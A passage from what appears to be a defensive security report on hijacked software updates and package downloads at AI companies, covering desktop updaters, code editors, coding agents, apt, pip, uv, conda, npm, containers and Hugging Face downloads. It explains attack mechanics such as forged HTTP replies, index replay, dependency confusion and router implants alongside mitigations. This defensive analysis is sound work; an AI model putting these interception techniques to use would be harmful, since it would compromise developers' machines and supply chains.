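At the far end of the VPN tunnel, traffic continues to the update server without the tunnel's protection. Plain HTTP requests are readable again from there, so the VPN's operator, or an attacker in the network it uses, could answer them in the update server's place. A company that runs its own VPN knows who operates that network, but a customer of a commercial service usually has to take the operator's word for it. The VPN program also has to be genuine, and attackers have tampered with the installers of two VPNs, IPany and QuickFox.

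## Desktop programs and coding tools used by AI staff

The published research on Evasive Panda, Blackwood, PlushDaemon and TheWizards doesn't identify any AI developer as the victim of a hijacked update. This is weak evidence that none has been a victim, because security firms rarely name victims and Volexity gave no information about the organisations targeted through the internet provider in 2023. The people who tampered with QuickFox's installer had some interest in programmers' computers, since their code looked for Git and Visual Studio Code, among other programs.

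Whether the attack would work against an AI company depends mostly on which programs its staff run and which networks they use.

### Sogou Pinyin, QQ and WPS Office

Tencent took years to repair part of Sogou Pinyin, a typing program that several groups have hijacked. Citizen Lab's *Please Do Not Make It Public* (2023) described flaws in the encryption that protects what Sogou's users type. Tencent at first replied that the issue posed little or no risk, according to an extract published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, but it had released corrected versions by 20 July 2023. It also promised to move all network traffic from the Windows and Android versions to HTTPS, in a document that Citizen Lab (2023) published.

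Tencent evidently missed a plain HTTP request for promotional vocabulary. SlippyNunchucks could still forge the reply to it in July 2026, and Tencent moved the request to HTTPS only in late October. It is not clear whether any other plain HTTP requests remain. ESET's recordings of PlushDaemon's attack show Sogou's update request itself travelling over HTTP, but ESET published them in November 2025 without dating them. Users may also need a new version of the program to benefit from the latest change. If so, anyone with an old copy has to download the fix through a channel that attackers have hijacked.

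QQ has several components that download files separately, so Tencent can fix one and leave another vulnerable. Evasive Panda abused QQUrlMgr, Blackwood abused Tencentdl, and in 2024 TheWizards forged the reply to a request for browser updates. ESET reported that Blackwood had also hijacked WPS Office, but didn't say which part of the program fetched the malicious file. ESET mentions no fix by Tencent or Kingsoft, the maker of WPS Office, in its accounts of these attacks.

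A company whose staff need QQ or WPS Office should treat these programs' updates as unsafe until it has tested them. It can install the program on an isolated computer, record the network traffic for a few days, and look for unencrypted requests that return program files, settings or download links. A clean recording is good evidence only for the version and days tested. The tester also has to check traffic unrelated to the updater, since Sogou's vocabulary request had nothing to do with updates.

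At an AI company, the people most likely to have these programs are Chinese speakers and staff in Asian offices whose customers or suppliers use them. In 2023, Citizen Lab cited market research attributing over 3.3 percent of visits to Sogou's website to the United States, nearly 1.8 percent to Taiwan and over 1.5 percent to Japan. Website visits are a poor guide to the number of users, but these figures suggest that people outside China use the program. One of Blackwood's victims was a Chinese speaker connected to the network of a British research university, a setting fairly similar to an AI laboratory.

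People who write in Chinese need a typing program, and the users in these cases were the targets of the spying, so none of this is a reason to suspect an employee. A company can set a rule about the program for all staff, who are more likely to follow it if they have a good replacement. Windows and macOS both include pinyin keyboards, which Microsoft and Apple maintain as part of the operating system.

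Citizen Lab (2024) found critical flaws in the cloud-based keyboard apps of eight out of nine vendors and recommends that people at risk consider a keyboard that works entirely on the device. This advice addresses eavesdropping on keystrokes, but an on-device keyboard may still download updates, so a company would have to check separately how it does so.

### AMD's updater and other hardware tools

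Hardware makers' updaters can be on any employee's computer, whatever language that person speaks. In 2016 the security company Duo tested the updaters preinstalled on laptops from Lenovo, HP, Acer, Dell and Asus. SecurityWeek reported that each had at least one flaw that let an attacker on the network path run code with the highest Windows privileges.

AMD made a similar mistake, which a researcher found in January 2026 while investigating a console window that AMD's AutoUpdate program kept opening on his new gaming PC. *The RCE that AMD wouldn’t fix* (RCE means remote code execution), by MrBruh, explains that the program fetched its list of updates over HTTPS, but the download addresses in the list all used plain HTTP. The program then ran whatever it downloaded without checking a signature. Attackers on a router or at an internet provider could have replaced the download with their own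 program, which according to Tom's Hardware would have run with administrator permissions.

AMD had protected the manifest but not the installer, a gap that a hash in the manifest could have closed.

MrBruh reported the flaw on 6 February. AMD pays researchers for some reports, but its rules exclude attacks that depend on intercepting traffic, and AMD declared his report out of scope within a day. He published his findings, which attracted a lot of attention. AMD then agreed to investigate and asked him to take the article down until it had a fix. TechSpot writes that AMD later changed its rules to require researchers to withhold findings in this way. Excluding interception attacks gives researchers less reason to look for the kind of flaw that Evasive Panda and PlushDaemon exploit.

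AMD (2026) acknowledged the flaw in a bulletin on 9 June and rated its severity at 7.7 out of 10. The bulletin lists three optional tools:

| Tool | Fixed version | Release date |
|---|---|---|
| Ryzen Master, for adjusting processor settings | 2.14.3 | 13 March 2026 |
| µProf, for measuring how programs perform | 5.3 | 12 May 2026 |
| AMD Management Console | 14.0.0 | 29 May 2026 |

Of the programs on AMD's list, an AI company's engineers are most likely to have µProf, because they may use it to find out why a program runs slowly on an AMD processor. The list does not include AMD's graphics drivers.

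AMD told MrBruh that the new updater in Ryzen Master uses HTTPS and verifies signatures. His tests confirmed the HTTPS, but he says the updater checks the downloaded file only with CRC-32, a short checksum meant to detect accidental damage. An attacker can easily adjust a malicious file to match the expected checksum. AMD's bulletin doesn't describe the new checks. If MrBruh is right, the fix protects against interception, but an intruder on AMD's server could still replace an update, as happened at AOMEI.

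MrBruh also doubts that the flaw in the old updater was still exploitable when he published, because AMD had moved its update list to another domain and the old program crashes when the server redirects it there. The crash prevents the program from updating itself, so he advises people to uninstall AMD's software and download the new versions from AMD's website.

According to GCVE (2026), a vulnerability catalogue, Lenovo's FileZ application did not check certificates properly before version 10.12.3.0, so anyone able to intercept its traffic might have been able to run code on the computer. The March 2026 entry lists no known exploitation.

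A flaw in MSI Center, the control program for MSI's computers, is harder to judge. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-27813* (2025) records only that versions before 2.0.52.0 did not validate the signatures of Windows programs. An interceptor would also have needed a way to alter the files in transit, and the entry doesn't mention one.

Other recent flaws in these tools require an attacker to have access to the computer first. MrBruh's *MSI Center* describes a service that let any logged-in user run any program with the highest Windows privileges. MSI fixed the flaw in June 2026. Dell's *DSA-2026-215* (2026) covers a flaw in a component of its update tools that could let a user with few privileges write files where they had no right to. Neither flaw helps an attacker hijack an update, but someone who had already hijacked the update of an ordinary program could use either flaw to go from the user's privileges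 to control of the whole machine.

### Code editors and their extensions

Microsoft's code editor, Visual Studio Code (VS Code), updates itself by default on Windows and macOS, and new versions come out weekly. Microsoft's *Manage updates in enterprise environments* lists the update servers and explains how administrators can control updates, but does not cover what the updater checks before it installs a new version. On Linux, updates come through the package manager or Snap, a separate system for distributing programs.

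Extensions add features to the editor, such as an AI assistant or support for a programming language. They update through a separate channel, so the policy that switches off the editor's updater doesn't affect them. An extension has the same permissions as VS Code, according to Microsoft's *Extension runtime security*. It can read and write files, contact servers and start other programs. On a developer's computer, those files usually include source code and often passwords or keys.

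Microsoft's Marketplace, the official source of VS Code extensions, scans each new version for malware and signs it. Microsoft (2025) states that VS Code checks this signature by default when it installs an extension. An attacker on the network path can't forge the signature, so a substituted extension should fail the check even if the attacker gets around HTTPS.

The signature comes from the Marketplace, not the extension's author. If an attacker stole the author's account and published a malicious version, the Marketplace would sign that too, unless one of its scans detected it. Microsoft can later add the extension to a block list, which makes VS Code uninstall it automatically, but the extension may already have copied the user's keys.

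Cursor, an AI code editor made by Anysphere, takes its extensions from the Open VSX Registry rather than Microsoft's marketplace, according to a reply in the Cursor forum thread *How to install exact extension of VS code in Cursor*. Microsoft's scans and signatures therefore don't cover them, and a company that has approved an extension in VS Code needs to check the Open VSX copy as well. The user who started the thread had found the same extension under different publisher names in the two editors and worried that one was malicious, but both were legitimate.

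Cursor has also moved distribution of its editor to its own release system. Cursor's *Security Update* explains that the company learned on 4 February 2025 of a flaw at ToDesktop, one of its suppliers. Cursor made the move even though ToDesktop fixed the flaw and found that nobody had exploited it. An intruder at ToDesktop can no longer reach Cursor's users through the editor's updates, but Cursor now has to protect the release system itself.

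A reply in the Cursor forum thread *Cursor Automatic Updater* says the team knows of a gap in signing but gives no date for closing it. Anysphere signs the main installer, so the gap probably concerns other files that the updater runs. This doesn't show that Cursor would accept a forged update, but companies that allow only signed programs have to make an exception for Cursor or distribute its updates themselves.

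### Coding agents

Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are coding agents. The user describes a task, and an AI model reads the project, edits files and runs commands to complete it.

Claude Code installed with Anthropic's own installer checks for updates at startup and periodically while running. It installs them in the background, and they take effect the next time it starts. Each release has a manifest with SHA-256 hashes of the program files for every platform, and Anthropic has signed the manifest since version 2.1.89. Anthropic also code-signs the macOS and Windows programs but not the Linux ones, so Linux users have to rely on the signed manifest or on Anthropic's signed package repositories.

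Anthropic's documentation explains how a user can verify the manifest by hand, but not whether the background updater does so itself. The public key is on the same server as the program files, so an intruder there might replace the key as well. Anthropic prints the key's fingerprint in its documentation so users can check the key before trusting it. Administrators can also set a minimum version, and the updater won't install anything older. That would limit an attacker trying to send an old, properly signed version with known flaws.

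OpenAI recommends installing Codex by downloading a script over HTTPS from chatgpt.com and running it immediately. The script gets the program from OpenAI's release server, or from GitHub if that server is unavailable. An attacker on the network path could block access to OpenAI's server to force the script to use GitHub, but would gain little because GitHub's downloads also use HTTPS.

According to Crosley's *Install and Update Codex CLI*, OpenAI also publishes a signed copy of the Windows installation script, and the installation includes a SHA-256 check. The suggested Windows command tells PowerShell to bypass its script execution policy, so the signature helps only users who check it themselves. Crosley also found that a background server, which Codex starts by default for some sessions, has its own updater. On older installations, this updater can also change the main program. To control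 which version its staff use, a company would have to find and manage both updaters.

Plugins are another update channel. GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support autoUpdate for plugin marketplaces* (August 2026) announced that administrators could have supported versions of its Copilot assistant update plugins automatically. Administrators can turn this on separately for each marketplace their company allows. The announcement doesn't mention any check on the plugins.

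These tools are much better protected against interception than QQ's 2024 update request or AMD's old updater, but a successful attack on one could be worse. A malicious agent has the same permissions as any other program running under the user's account, but its activity would attract less attention. ManageEngine's software detected the AOMEI attack because a backup program had installed a remote-administration tool, whereas an agent is expected to open command lines, read hundreds of files and send data to a remote server.

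Developers also tend to run agents where the most useful data is. At an AI company, an agent might run on a server with access to training code or under an account that can reach stored models.

The agent's own safety settings would not help, because the attacker would have replaced the program that applies them. Claude Code can restrict commands with a sandbox on some systems, though not when it runs directly on Windows, but a malicious version could leave the sandbox out. Limits that the operating system or a virtual machine enforces from outside the agent would still work. For example, a company can run the agent under a separate account with access to one project and only the keys that project needs.

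### Home routers and hotel networks

Employees working from home depend on routers that their company usually can't inspect. Forest Blizzard's campaign shows that espionage groups attack such routers on a large scale. An attacker who controls one could forge replies to plain HTTP requests from QQ or an old AMD tool, but not to requests from a coding agent that properly checks its HTTPS connections.

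The company's VPN would protect a work laptop from this kind of hijacking, but a personal computer usually doesn't have it. If an employee logs in to work accounts from a personal computer, an intruder can steal those logins without breaking into a company machine.

A hotel guest cannot know who controls the router or whether it carries an implant such as EdgeStepper. Spellbinder would work only if the hotel's network passes one guest's broadcasts to the others, which some networks prevent.

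A hotel's login page also delays the VPN, so programs that check for updates at startup may do so unprotected. Travellers should install updates before leaving and refuse any program or certificate that a login page offers, since Secret Blizzard used such a page in Moscow. Using a phone's mobile connection avoids the hotel's router, but not an attacker at the mobile provider.

Malware picked up on a hotel network can also reach the office, because backdoors such as WizardNet and SlowStepper should keep working on other networks.

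### What a company can do

Removing updaters that nobody needs is the easiest measure. AMD describes the affected programs as optional tools, and many employees could do without them. If a hardware maker's program is necessary, the employer can install new versions itself and block the updater's access to the internet.

For tools that developers need, the company can centrally download each version once over a trusted connection, check its signature and distribute it to staff, so laptops no longer fetch updates from home or hotel networks. Administrators can switch off VS Code's updater through a policy, and Microsoft's *Centrally manage VS Code settings with policies* explains how to send policies to many computers at once. Claude Code has one setting that stops only background updates and another that also blocks manual ones. Advice on the Cursor forum is to disable Cursor's updater and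 distribute the full installer through Intune, Microsoft's device-management service.

A company that does this becomes responsible for releasing security fixes quickly. Some AI features in VS Code may also stop working if the installed version is older than the company's Copilot settings require.

A flaw in the system a company uses to deploy software can expose every computer it manages, even those from which it has removed every other unsafe updater. GCVE (2025) records that the agent of ConnectWise Automate, a program for managing many computers remotely, did not fully verify the updates it downloaded. ConnectWise says that companies running their own Automate servers could set the agents to use HTTP, which let an attacker on the network substitute malicious updates. Version 2025.9 enforces HTTPS.

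Companies can also have Windows run only approved programs. The rule should list the publishers the company trusts rather than accept any valid signature, because the ShadowPad files that Talos found with DKnife were validly signed. It should also cover DLLs. Blackwood's malware used a genuine component of Rising Antivirus to load a malicious DLL, and a rule that checked only the main program might have allowed this.

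One of the workarounds suggested for Cursor could weaken this protection. Windows can automatically trust anything Intune installs, as well as files from programs Intune starts. The forum reply says this should also cover Cursor's own updates, depending on the company's settings. If it does, Windows might also trust a malicious file downloaded by a hijacked updater. Turning off Cursor's updater and approving each version separately would be safer.

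Administrators can limit VS Code to an approved list of extensions. This would not prevent a malicious update to an approved extension, but it would leave fewer publishers whose accounts an attacker could steal.

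## Operating-system, Python and container packages

Developers install much of their software through package managers, programs that download packages from a shared repository along with any other packages those need. One command can fetch hundreds of files, and an automated build may repeat it many times a day. This gives an attacker on the network path far more chances to interfere than a desktop program that updates occasionally. A machine-learning project often uses several package managers, which differ in what they check.

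| Channel | How files travel by default | What the client checks by default | Common setting that weakens the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| apt (Debian, Ubuntu) | Often plain HTTP | Signature on the index, then each package's hash | Marking a repository as trusted |
| pip (Python) | HTTPS | Server's certificate | Marking a host as trusted |
| uv (Python) | HTTPS | Certificate, plus hashes in the project's lock file | Allowing an insecure host |
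| conda | HTTPS | Certificate, plus a hash from the index | Switching off certificate checks |
| npm (JavaScript) | HTTPS | Certificate, plus hashes in the project's lock file | Switching off certificate checks |
| Docker images | HTTPS | Certificate, plus hashes of the image's parts | Listing a registry as insecure |
| Install scripts | HTTPS, if the address specifies it | Certificate | Telling the download tool to ignore certificate errors |

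### apt and its signed index

Debian and Ubuntu, two Linux distributions common on servers, use the package manager apt, which often downloads over plain HTTP. In May 2024 the page *CVE 2019-3462* on Launchpad, Ubuntu's bug tracker, still listed as confirmed a complaint that Ubuntu's repositories were not available over HTTPS, although some mirrors do offer it. Anyone on the network path can see which packages a computer downloads, and so learn which known flaws it may have, but altering the packages is much harder.

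APT's manual describes how Debian protects its packages. A developer signs each new package before uploading it. Debian checks and removes that signature, then lists the package's hash in an index called the Packages file. It puts that file's hash in another file, called Release, which it signs with the archive's private key. The matching public key comes with the operating system, so apt has it before contacting any server.

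Suppose Debian distributed Tidemark, the invented note-taking program, and an attacker with an implant like EdgeStepper on an office router redirected apt to a hijacking node. The Packages file lists the genuine package's hash, 7c1e, and the signed Release file lists the Packages file's hash, 5e20. If the attacker replaces only the package, apt computes b09d instead of 7c1e and refuses to install it. The attacker can change the Packages file to list b09d, but that changes the file's own hash to a913, which doesn't match the 5e20 in the Release file. If the attacker changes the Release file too, Debian's signature no longer matches it, and only someone with the private key can make a valid new one. QQ's updater failed at this last step because it contained the key needed to forge its instructions.

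These checks also protect against a malicious mirror, but not against an intruder on the server that signs the index or someone who has stolen the signing key.

By default, apt refuses to download from a repository that has no signed Release file. An administrator can reduce this refusal to a warning, or mark the repository as trusted to remove the warning too. Administrators may be tempted to do this for internal repositories with unsigned indexes. If such a repository uses plain HTTP, an attacker on the path can replace any package downloaded from it.

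### Old indexes and a flaw in apt itself

An attacker who cannot forge a new index can still replay an old one with a valid signature. Debian began putting an expiry date in its Release files in 2008, at first seven days ahead for the main archive (Debian, *Bug#499897*, 2008). A participant in the bug discussion pointed out that apt would also have to reject files without a date, or attackers could replay undated files that Debian had already signed.

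Vogt's *Please support Valid-Until in release files for security.ubuntu.com* asked Ubuntu for the same protection, and the request was still open in September 2024. If Ubuntu has not acted since, an attacker could save today's security index and keep sending it for months, and apt would not detect that it was old. Repositories outside the distributions have the same problem, and Tor Project's *use Valid-Until field to prevent downgrade attacks for deb.torproject.org* requests a fix for one of them.

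An expiry date does not prevent every substitution. Debian's *Bug#863317* (2017) describes an attacker who answers requests for Debian's security repository with files from its main archive, which are current and validly signed but lack the security updates. The reporter attached a working demonstration. One developer replied that Debian could fix this by tying the security repository to a particular key. The reporter noted that the tie might last only as long as the old Release file was valid, so an attacker might wait for it to expire. Since version 1.5, apt has required the user to confirm changes to a repository's descriptive details, such as its origin or codename. That should expose the swap on a computer that has already fetched the genuine security index.

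Administrators can also turn off the expiry check, for example to install old packages from an archive. If they leave it off, the attacker can again replay an old index.

The signature check also depends on apt's own code being sound. In January 2019 Ubuntu published details of CVE-2019-3462, a flaw that let an attacker on the network path run code as root, the most powerful account, on a computer installing any package. Max Justicz, who found the flaw, describes the attack in *Remote Code Execution in apt/apt-get*. apt has a worker process that downloads files and reports their hashes to the main process. When a server redirected the worker to another address, the worker copied text from the server's reply into its own report without sanitizing it. The attacker could use that text to insert a false message that the download had finished, along with the hash from the genuine index. The main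 process accepted the malicious file because the reported hash matched the index.

Ubuntu's *CVE-2019-3462* (2019) rates the severity of the apt flaw at 8.1 out of 10. Its description covers apt versions up to 1.4.8, but that range is too narrow, since Ubuntu also had to fix 1.7.0. Users normally receive apt fixes through apt itself, and Justicz advised them to disable redirects while installing this one. SecurityWeek notes that both a malicious mirror and an attacker on the network path could exploit the flaw. HTTPS would have stopped only the attacker on the path, but that is a good reason to use it even where the package index is signed.

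### CUDA and other added repositories

A new installation of Debian or Ubuntu already has the distribution's keys, but a user who adds another company's repository also needs that company's key. APT's manual advises getting it over a trusted channel. If the user downloads it over plain HTTP, an attacker can substitute a different key and sign a false index with it, and every later check will succeed. Once the user moves to a network the attacker doesn't control, apt will reject the genuine repository's signature. This looks like a fault at the repository, and many people would respond by downloading the key again.

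Under an older practice, users added new keys to a general list that apt accepted for every repository, so an attacker's key on that list could also sign a false copy of Debian's own archive. Administrators can now limit a key to one repository.

CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running calculations on its graphics processors (GPUs), is the most important such case for AI developers. Ubuntu includes NVIDIA's drivers in its own signed archive, but people who want a newer version of CUDA often add NVIDIA's repository. Following NVIDIA's usual instructions, they use HTTPS to download a small package containing NVIDIA's key, then install it without apt. The installation tool does not normally check a signature, so only HTTPS protects this step. After that, apt checks the signature on NVIDIA's package index as usual.

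NVIDIA also offers a single installer that the user runs as root. The company publishes checksums, but the user has to compare them, and an intruder on the website might change both the installer and the checksums. A malicious driver would be worse than most other malicious packages, because part of a GPU driver runs inside the operating system's kernel. On a shared training server, it could read the data of everyone who uses the machine.

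A laptop needs to download the repository's signing key only once, but a container build that adds NVIDIA's repository may download it again every time it runs without a cached copy. A mistake such as switching off the certificate check then exposes each of those builds.

### How pip and uv check Python packages

Python programmers mostly get packages from the Python Package Index (PyPI), using pip or the newer tool uv. According to *PEP 458* (Kuppusamy, Diaz and colleagues, 2013), pip once downloaded from PyPI without TLS and checked files against MD5 hashes sent over the same unprotected connection. An attacker on the path could change any package. PyPI moved to encrypted connections after the Python Software Foundation announced in January 2013 that intruders had broken into the Python project's wikis.

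pip's *HTTPS Certificates* explains that pip has verified certificates by default since version 1.3, to prevent interception. pip's *Secure installs* seems to contradict this, because it warns that by default pip makes no checks against "remote tampering". Both are right if that phrase refers to the server's side. A router implant cannot imitate PyPI to a pip that checks certificates, but pip would accept a file that an intruder had altered at PyPI or in the delivery network that distributes its files. PyPI sends a hash with each download link, but pip uses it only to detect damaged downloads.

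Developers can get better protection by putting the expected hashes in the project's own requirements file. pip then refuses any package whose hash differs, even if an attacker has obtained a false certificate for PyPI, as someone did for jabber.ru. If one package in the file has a hash, pip requires one for every package, including dependencies, because an attacker could slip malicious code in through a package without one, according to its documentation. Version 26.2 added an option that turns off this rule and verifies only the hashes in the file.

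The hashes must come from a good copy. pip can list the hashes of the packages it has just downloaded, but a developer who does this on a compromised connection with certificate checks switched off will record the hash of the attacker's file. From then on, pip will accept only the malicious file.

uv makes hash checking much easier, because it stores hashes in a lock file, a record of every package version the project uses. Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *how to pin dependencies with hashes in uv* reports that uv compares each download with the lock file and stops if they differ. pip's support for a standard lock file is newer, and pip's documentation still calls it experimental. MLflow's *Secure Installs*, written for users of a popular machine-learning tool, recommends a separate program to generate the hashes for pip.

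PyPI cannot easily measure how many users check packages against hashes recorded in their projects, because the check happens on the user's computer and the download looks the same to the server either way. A researcher could count the hashes in public projects, but that would leave out companies' private code.

One setting turns off the certificate check. If a company's internal index uses plain HTTP, pip ignores the index and prints a warning. The warning, as reproduced by Lightrun, includes the option that makes pip accept the host anyway, and a developer in a hurry will probably copy it. uv has an equivalent setting for hosts whose certificates it should not verify, according to its maker, Astral. Some companies inspect employees' web traffic through a proxy with its own certificate, which causes errors that tempt people to use these settings. Adding the company's root certificate to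 the computer fixes the errors without removing the check. Since version 24.2, pip has made this easier by using the operating system's list of certificates by default.

### Extra package indexes

Machine-learning projects often use more than one package index. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, has its own index with separate builds for different CUDA versions. Astral's *Package indexes* uses the PyTorch index as its main example of how to add an index.

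pip gives no index priority over another. It searches all of them and normally takes the highest suitable version. If a company has an internal package called, say, tidemark-tools, an attacker can upload a package with the same name and a higher version number to PyPI, and pip will choose it. This is called dependency confusion. It happened to PyTorch's experimental nightly builds in December 2022, when pip installed a malicious package called torchtriton from PyPI in place of the one on PyTorch's index. HTTPS could not help, since PyPI really was distributing the file.

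Astral's *Compatibility with pip and pip-tools* explains that uv, unlike pip, stops at the first index that has the package and searches added indexes before PyPI. This prevents the torchtriton attack as long as the company's own index has the package.

Under either rule, an attacker who can forge replies from the added index can replace packages that the project would otherwise receive safely from PyPI. Suppose a company's internal index uses plain HTTP and a developer has told pip to trust it. An attacker on the local network with a tool like Spellbinder could impersonate the index and offer version 99 of NumPy, a mathematics package that the project normally gets from PyPI. pip would choose this version because its number is higher. If the developer had also allowed the insecure host in uv, uv would choose it because it searches that index first. uv can restrict an index to packages that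 the project explicitly assigns to it, which protects all other packages. Hashes recorded before the attack would also prevent the substitution.

pip and uv can both ignore packages uploaded within the last few days. InfoQ (2026) describes this "cooldown" as a feature of pip 26.1. It gives others time to discover a malicious release, and it would often be enough. In 2025 PyPI handled 66 percent of malware reports within four hours and 92 percent within a day, according to PyPI (2025), though some malware takes longer to attract a report. The cooldown also delays security fixes. It does nothing against an attacker who can forge the index, because the upload date comes from there.

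### Attestations and signed metadata at PyPI

Since late 2024, PyPI has accepted attestations, which are signed statements of where a package came from, usually a code repository and the automated process there that published it. *PEP 740* (Woodruff, Tuesca and Ingram, 2024) sets out the standard. Projects that publish through the official GitHub workflow usually get attestations without changing anything, according to *Attestations* (2024) by Trail of Bits, a security company that helped PyPI build the system.

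At launch, projects could add attestations only through GitHub's automation, according to the forum thread *PyPI now supports digital attestations*. In 2025, PyPI extended support to every publishing service it trusts. That year, 17 percent of uploads included an attestation. The share among installed packages may differ considerably, because some packages get far more downloads than others.

Users gain little from attestations so far, because their tools don't check them. Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *Why pylock.toml Includes Digital Attestations* reported in 2026 that neither pip nor uv verifies a package's publisher before installing it, and that a pip plugin to do this had not yet shipped. Even a tool that did check could not reject every package without an attestation, since most have none, so an attacker who replaced a package could leave the attestation out.

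A lock file in the pylock.toml format can help because it records each package's publisher, so a person reviewing changes to the file can see if the publisher changes or disappears in a new version. Brett Cannon argues in *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations* that this would have alerted users to a recent case in which attackers uploaded malicious releases directly to PyPI. However, someone has to review the changes or write a short program that compares the lock file with the index.

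PyPI still lacks a signed index like Debian's, although Kuppusamy and colleagues first proposed one in 2013. Under their plan, PyPI would publish signed lists of its files and their hashes, along with a short-lived signed timestamp to stop attackers from replaying an old list. It would keep the most important keys offline. pip would need separate work to check the signatures. The Python project accepted the proposal, but EuroPython's *It's happening* (July 2024) reported that it had not reached production. The proposal's status was still "Accepted" in February 2026, while the attestation standard is "Final".

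The delay may be partly due to the kind of attacks PyPI faces. A member of Python's security response team wrote in the forum thread on *PEP 458* that they knew of no case of anyone corrupting PyPI's stored data in a way that the signed lists would detect, whereas attackers uploaded malicious packages every day that the lists would describe as legitimate. This is a fair argument for giving signed lists lower priority, but the comment dates from the discussion of the proposal, and the lists would still be useful if someone broke into the delivery network or intercepted a client that ignores certificate errors.

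### conda and npm

conda, a package manager popular in scientific computing, installs compiled libraries such as CUDA as well as Python packages. It downloads an index over HTTPS and checks each package against a hash in it. The hash and the package come from the same source, so switching off certificate checks lets an attacker on the path replace both. conda also has an optional signature check, which is off by default.

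npm, the usual package manager for JavaScript, stores hashes in a lock file as uv does. The npm registry signs its packages too, but users have to run a separate command to verify the signatures. Neither measure stops an attacker who takes over a maintainer's account, as the Shai-Hulud worm did to many npm packages in 2025.

### Container tags, digests and signatures

A container image packages a program with the libraries it needs, so it runs the same way on any server. AI developers commonly start from an image that already contains CUDA and PyTorch. Docker and similar tools download images from a registry over HTTPS.

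Users usually request an image by its tag, such as "tidemark:4.3", a label that the publisher can move to a different image at any time. The registry returns a manifest, a small file that lists the image's parts and their hashes, and Docker checks each part against its hash. As in Tidemark's original update process, someone who can forge the registry's replies can forge the manifest and the parts together, so Docker relies on HTTPS to prevent this.

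A digest is the hash of an image's manifest. If a developer requests an image by its digest, Docker hashes the manifest it receives and rejects it if the hash doesn't match. The digest fixes the contents of the entire image, so it protects the download even over an untrusted connection, provided the digest came from a trustworthy source. The developer has to update the digest to receive security fixes.

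Users can also configure Docker to treat a registry as insecure, as people do for internal registries without a proper certificate. Docker then ignores certificate errors and falls back to plain HTTP if HTTPS is unavailable. An attacker on the path can block the HTTPS connection and answer the HTTP request with a malicious image. If the user requests an image by digest, Docker still rejects any image that doesn't match.

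Unlike a digest alone, a signature shows who published an image. Kuppusamy and colleagues mention Notary, a service for signing Docker images that uses the same framework they proposed for PyPI. Docker doesn't require signatures by default. Newer systems attach attestations like PyPI's. *Add attestations for release artifacts and Docker images* added them to the images for Ruff, a Python code checker. Users verify them with a separate command, so someone who only downloads and runs the image gets no benefit. A company that runs many containers can configure its servers to refuse images without an expected signature, so the check doesn't depend on developers remembering it.

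Pinning a base image protects only that image. If the build then installs packages with apt or pip, each of those downloads needs its own protection.

### Install scripts

Many makers of developer tools recommend installing them with a command that downloads a script and passes it straight to a shell to run, as OpenAI does for Codex and Astral does for uv. The shell does not verify the script, so the user relies on HTTPS and on any checks the script makes on the files it downloads.

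If the address begins with "http://" or has no prefix, curl, the most common download tool, normally makes its first request over plain HTTP. The real server may redirect it to HTTPS, but an attacker on the path can answer first with a different script. The Rust programming language's official install command restricts curl to HTTPS, which removes this risk. Another curl option ignores certificate errors, and people tend to add it to build files for the same reason they mark hosts as trusted in pip.

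Even over HTTPS, an attacker can cut the connection while an install script is being piped into a shell, and the shell may run the part it has received. That could leave a broken installation or, depending on where the script is cut off, delete the wrong files. Careful authors put the whole script inside a function and call it on the last line, so an incomplete copy does nothing. For important machines, a signed repository or a download checked against a hash from a trusted record is safer.

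### Internal mirrors and build systems

A company can keep copies of packages on an internal mirror and have employees' computers and build servers download only from there. Employees at home can reach the mirror through the company's VPN. The security team member in the PEP 458 thread said that most organisations in his position were using private mirrors of approved packages as a workaround. pip's documentation on repeatable installs describes hash checking as a labour-saving alternative, because nobody has to upload approved packages to a private server.

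The mirror's own downloads now matter much more, because it distributes any malicious file it fetches to everyone who uses it, possibly for months. A mirror that fetched AOMEI's files during one of the short periods of tampering would have kept serving the malicious copy long after AOMEI's server was clean again. It would also have preserved that copy as evidence, which AOMEI's customers did not have.

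How much computers have to trust the mirror depends on the package manager. apt downloads a signed index through the mirror, so every computer can still check the packages against Debian's signature, and the mirror cannot alter them unnoticed. This protection disappears if the company marks the mirror as trusted. If the company publishes its own selection of packages signed with its own key, computers check the company's signature instead of Debian's. pip has no signed index to check, so computers without recorded hashes have to accept whatever the mirror serves. Container image digests work equally well with or without a mirror.

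Some mirrors can also forward requests elsewhere without the user noticing. Astral notes that GitLab, a code-hosting platform that can serve as a private index, may forward requests without login details to PyPI. uv first tries without login details, so it could receive a public package with the same name as an internal one unless the developer sets it to always log in.

Companies often run package mirrors over plain HTTP because the network is internal. An infected laptop in the same office can still pose as the router, so the mirror needs HTTPS with a certificate that employees' computers accept. The mirror's own downloads also need more careful checks than an ordinary developer could make. Its operators can check apt and container signatures as files arrive, and fetch new Python packages through two unrelated networks, keeping them only if the copies match. Comparing the copies would catch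 tampering on one network path, but not at PyPI itself.

Build servers usually sit in data centres, where home routers and hotel networks cannot intercept their downloads. But a build that accepts a malicious package may include it in the company's own software, which the company then signs and sends to customers. Intercepting one connection would then cause a supply-chain compromise that the customers' signature checks would not detect.

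## Model and dataset downloads

AI developers also download trained models, most often from the Hugging Face Hub, a site where companies and researchers publish models and datasets. A model consists mainly of weights, the numbers learned in training, and its files can total hundreds of gigabytes. The Hub's standard client does little to check the contents of the files it receives, so it relies on HTTPS to stop attackers from altering them during the download.

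### One download from the Hub

Suppose one of the makers of Tidemark, the invented note-taking program, downloads a model with Hugging Face's command-line tool so that the program can summarise notes. The computer looks up huggingface.co and opens an HTTPS connection. If a router implant such as EdgeStepper sends the computer to a hijacking node, the node can't present a valid certificate for huggingface.co, so the tool disconnects.

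Hugging Face's command-line tool downloads the latest commit on a repository's main branch unless the developer asks for a particular version, according to the company's *Command Line Interface (CLI)*. A commit is a recorded state of the repository, identified by a 40-character hash. The owner can add commits at any time, so the same command may fetch different files later.

For each file, the client first requests a short description from the Hub. Hugging Face's *Source code for huggingface_hub.file_download* shows that this description includes the commit, the file's size, the download address and an identifier called the ETag. Hugging Face's *Downloading files* explains that a small file's ETag is its SHA-1 hash from Git, the version-control system behind the Hub. For large files such as weights, the ETag is normally the SHA-256 hash of the contents.

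Hugging Face now serves most large files from a storage system called Xet. *An introduction to XET, Hugging Face's storage system (part 1)* (2026) describes how Xet splits files into chunks of about 64 KiB, so that two versions of a model can share unchanged chunks. The client sends the file's Xet hash to Hugging Face and receives a list of chunks with short-lived signed links. It downloads the chunks, decompresses them and joins them in order. The signature on a link proves only that the client has permission to download the data.

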